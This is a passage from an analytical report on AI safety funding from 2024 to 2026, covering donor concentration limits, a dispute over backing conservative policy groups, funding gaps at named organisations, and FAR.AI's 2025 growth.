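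Policy groups also cared more than others about where their money came from. Coefficient Giving explains that conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy from recognisably European ones. Taking money from the wrong donor may make politicians less willing to listen to a think tank, whereas a research laboratory can usually accept money from anyone without losing influence.

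Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees also want only a minority of their income to come from any single donor. A group that will take at most a share *s* of its income from Good Ventures can accept *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars from it for each dollar from other donors. A group with $200,000 from other donors could therefore accept $800,000 from Good Ventures at a limit of 80%, the share Todd says is common, but only $200,000 at a limit of 50%. A group trying to become more independent could end up with a much smaller budget, even though Good Ventures was willing to give it more.

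### The dispute over conservative groups

Open Philanthropy's AI policy lead agreed that Good Ventures was not the right funder for some conservative advocacy, but argued the main problem was a lack of good projects. His team had searched for years and found only a few that met its standard, although millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them. In the past year, Open Philanthropy had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors towards work on catastrophic risks, including some to organisations that Good Ventures had dropped.

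Habryka disagreed. He thought Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced and that the other donors turned down most of its recommendations, so founders would have good reason to avoid working with the political right. He also doubted that Open Philanthropy knew most of the people who could do this work well.

Habryka's 95% seems too high, at least as a simple share of the money, since donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% in 2024. But Habryka wanted to exclude grants that those donors would have made anyway, which would bring the figure closer to his.

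The policy lead confirmed that the other donors declined most recommendations but said that the groups often found money in the end. Both can be true. If ten donors each independently declined 80% of recommendations, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one would accept a given group. The real chance would be lower because donors tend to agree about which groups to fund.

The way the field was funded may partly explain the lack of conservative projects. Most people in AI policy were left of centre, as the policy lead acknowledged, and a founder who knew the largest donor was unlikely to help would be less inclined to start a conservative group. The number of good proposals Open Philanthropy received is therefore weak evidence of how many there would have been if conservative groups had had a reliable donor.

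In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed its position. It became willing to support research on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and to consider more conservative AI policy work case by case. Open Philanthropy expected this to change little because it was already working with other donors. The next day, Open Philanthropy still cited conservative policy groups as an example of good opportunities that might not suit Good Ventures.

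Other excluded groups struggled to find long-term replacement funding. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a discussion of the cuts, one person wrote that some money had been found for the next year or two but that nobody had made a long-term commitment.

### Todd's list of gaps

Todd named about a dozen organisations and programmes that could use more money at the end of 2024, including some that had grown quickly and some that Good Ventures had dropped.

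| Organisation | Todd's reason for including it |
|---|---|
| SecureBio | SFF gave it $250,000, and Todd would have liked it to get $1 million |
| Apollo Research | SFF gave it $250,000 towards a budget in the millions |
| METR | Its computing costs were rising very quickly |
| Center for AI Safety | It and its political arm could use more than SFF's $2.7 million |
| Lightcone | It faced a major shortfall |
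| MATS | It could take more trainees |
| Non-Trivial | It was $1 million short |

He also suggested national policy groups outside America, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain and CeSIA in France, and funds that make small grants to individuals.

The list shows where Todd thought extra money would do good, so being on it doesn't mean an organisation had failed to recover. METR appeared on it two months after announcing $17 million, and MATS appeared after receiving its largest known grants. Lightcone, by contrast, had lost its main donor. Todd presented the list as a rough lower limit on what another $10 million could achieve, a modest sum compared with the well over $100 million the field received that year.

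Todd also had an interest in the SFF round he had helped to judge, and his estimate of the higher standard was personal. Coefficient Giving reached a similar conclusion in 2025, though, when it said it could usually offer other donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was trying to attract donors, so it may have been optimistic, but the claim also implied that Good Ventures was missing some of the best projects, which Coefficient Giving had little reason to exaggerate.

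### Whether money or people were scarcer

Some people in the field thought that good projects and grantmakers were scarcer than money. Favaloro gave both shortages as reasons for Open Philanthropy's low technical spending. But Wentworth wrote in July 2023 that a shortage of money had recently become the main constraint on alignment funding, after years of grantmakers complaining about too few good projects and people.

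Funders faced different shortages, which explains much of the disagreement over whether money or staff limited grantmaking. Open Philanthropy had money but too few staff to assess applications. The LTFF had people who wanted to approve more grants but not enough money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reported both shortages at the same time. Extra money would have produced more grants almost immediately at the LTFF, but would have changed little at Open Philanthropy until it hired more staff.

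Open Philanthropy could have eased both problems by giving more to the LTFF. But the LTFF wanted to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which in turn wanted to reduce the risk to its reputation from their close connection. These aims are reasonable, but in 2023 they kept money from some of the people best placed to give it out.

A lack of money can also make it hard to hire skilled people. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes explained that METR, which she leads, could not recruit some people partly because it could not raise enough money to keep up with the rapidly rising pay at AI companies. A nonprofit that cannot find a researcher at $200,000 a year might find one at $400,000. It would then need twice as much money to do the same work, so total funding could rise without the field growing.

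The argument that people and organisations are scarcer than money became stronger as more money arrived. In 2026, EA Funds argued that the field lacked enough organisations to use the donations it expected from people who had become rich through AI. It cited an estimate that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. EA Funds thought small grants would help address the shortage, because a first $25,000 often determines whether someone can try an idea. Many organisations that could have used large grants in 2026 would have needed a small one in 2023 or 2024, when small grants were hardest to get.

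### What later growth looked like at FAR.AI

FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit founded in 2022, was one of the established groups that benefited most from the growth in 2025. It had received $3.1 million in SFF's first round of 2023. In December 2024, Todd still thought Good Ventures was probably giving too little to groups like it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reported that it received commitments of more than $30 million during 2025.

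FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It also planned to start a team on technical questions in AI policy, support at least 20 fellows a year, and hold three international workshops a year instead of two. The funding commitments probably cover several years. If they covered three, FAR.AI would have about $10 million a year, or roughly $330,000 for each of 30 researchers, and that money would also have to cover its fellowships and events.

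FAR.AI's main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund (backed by AI companies), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. FAR.AI did not say how much each had promised. These funders were not fully independent of one another, since Jaan Tallinn helped pay for both SFF and the AI Safety Fund, and Coefficient Giving had supported the Georgetown centre. Still, losing one of them would probably harm FAR.AI less than losing Open Philanthropy would have harmed Epoch AI in 2023.

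FAR.AI's commitments for that year were nearly as large as all the LTFF's grants since its founding. An established group could bring together five large funders, hire staff and plan for several years. In the same year, the LTFF gave individuals and new projects $1.2 million.
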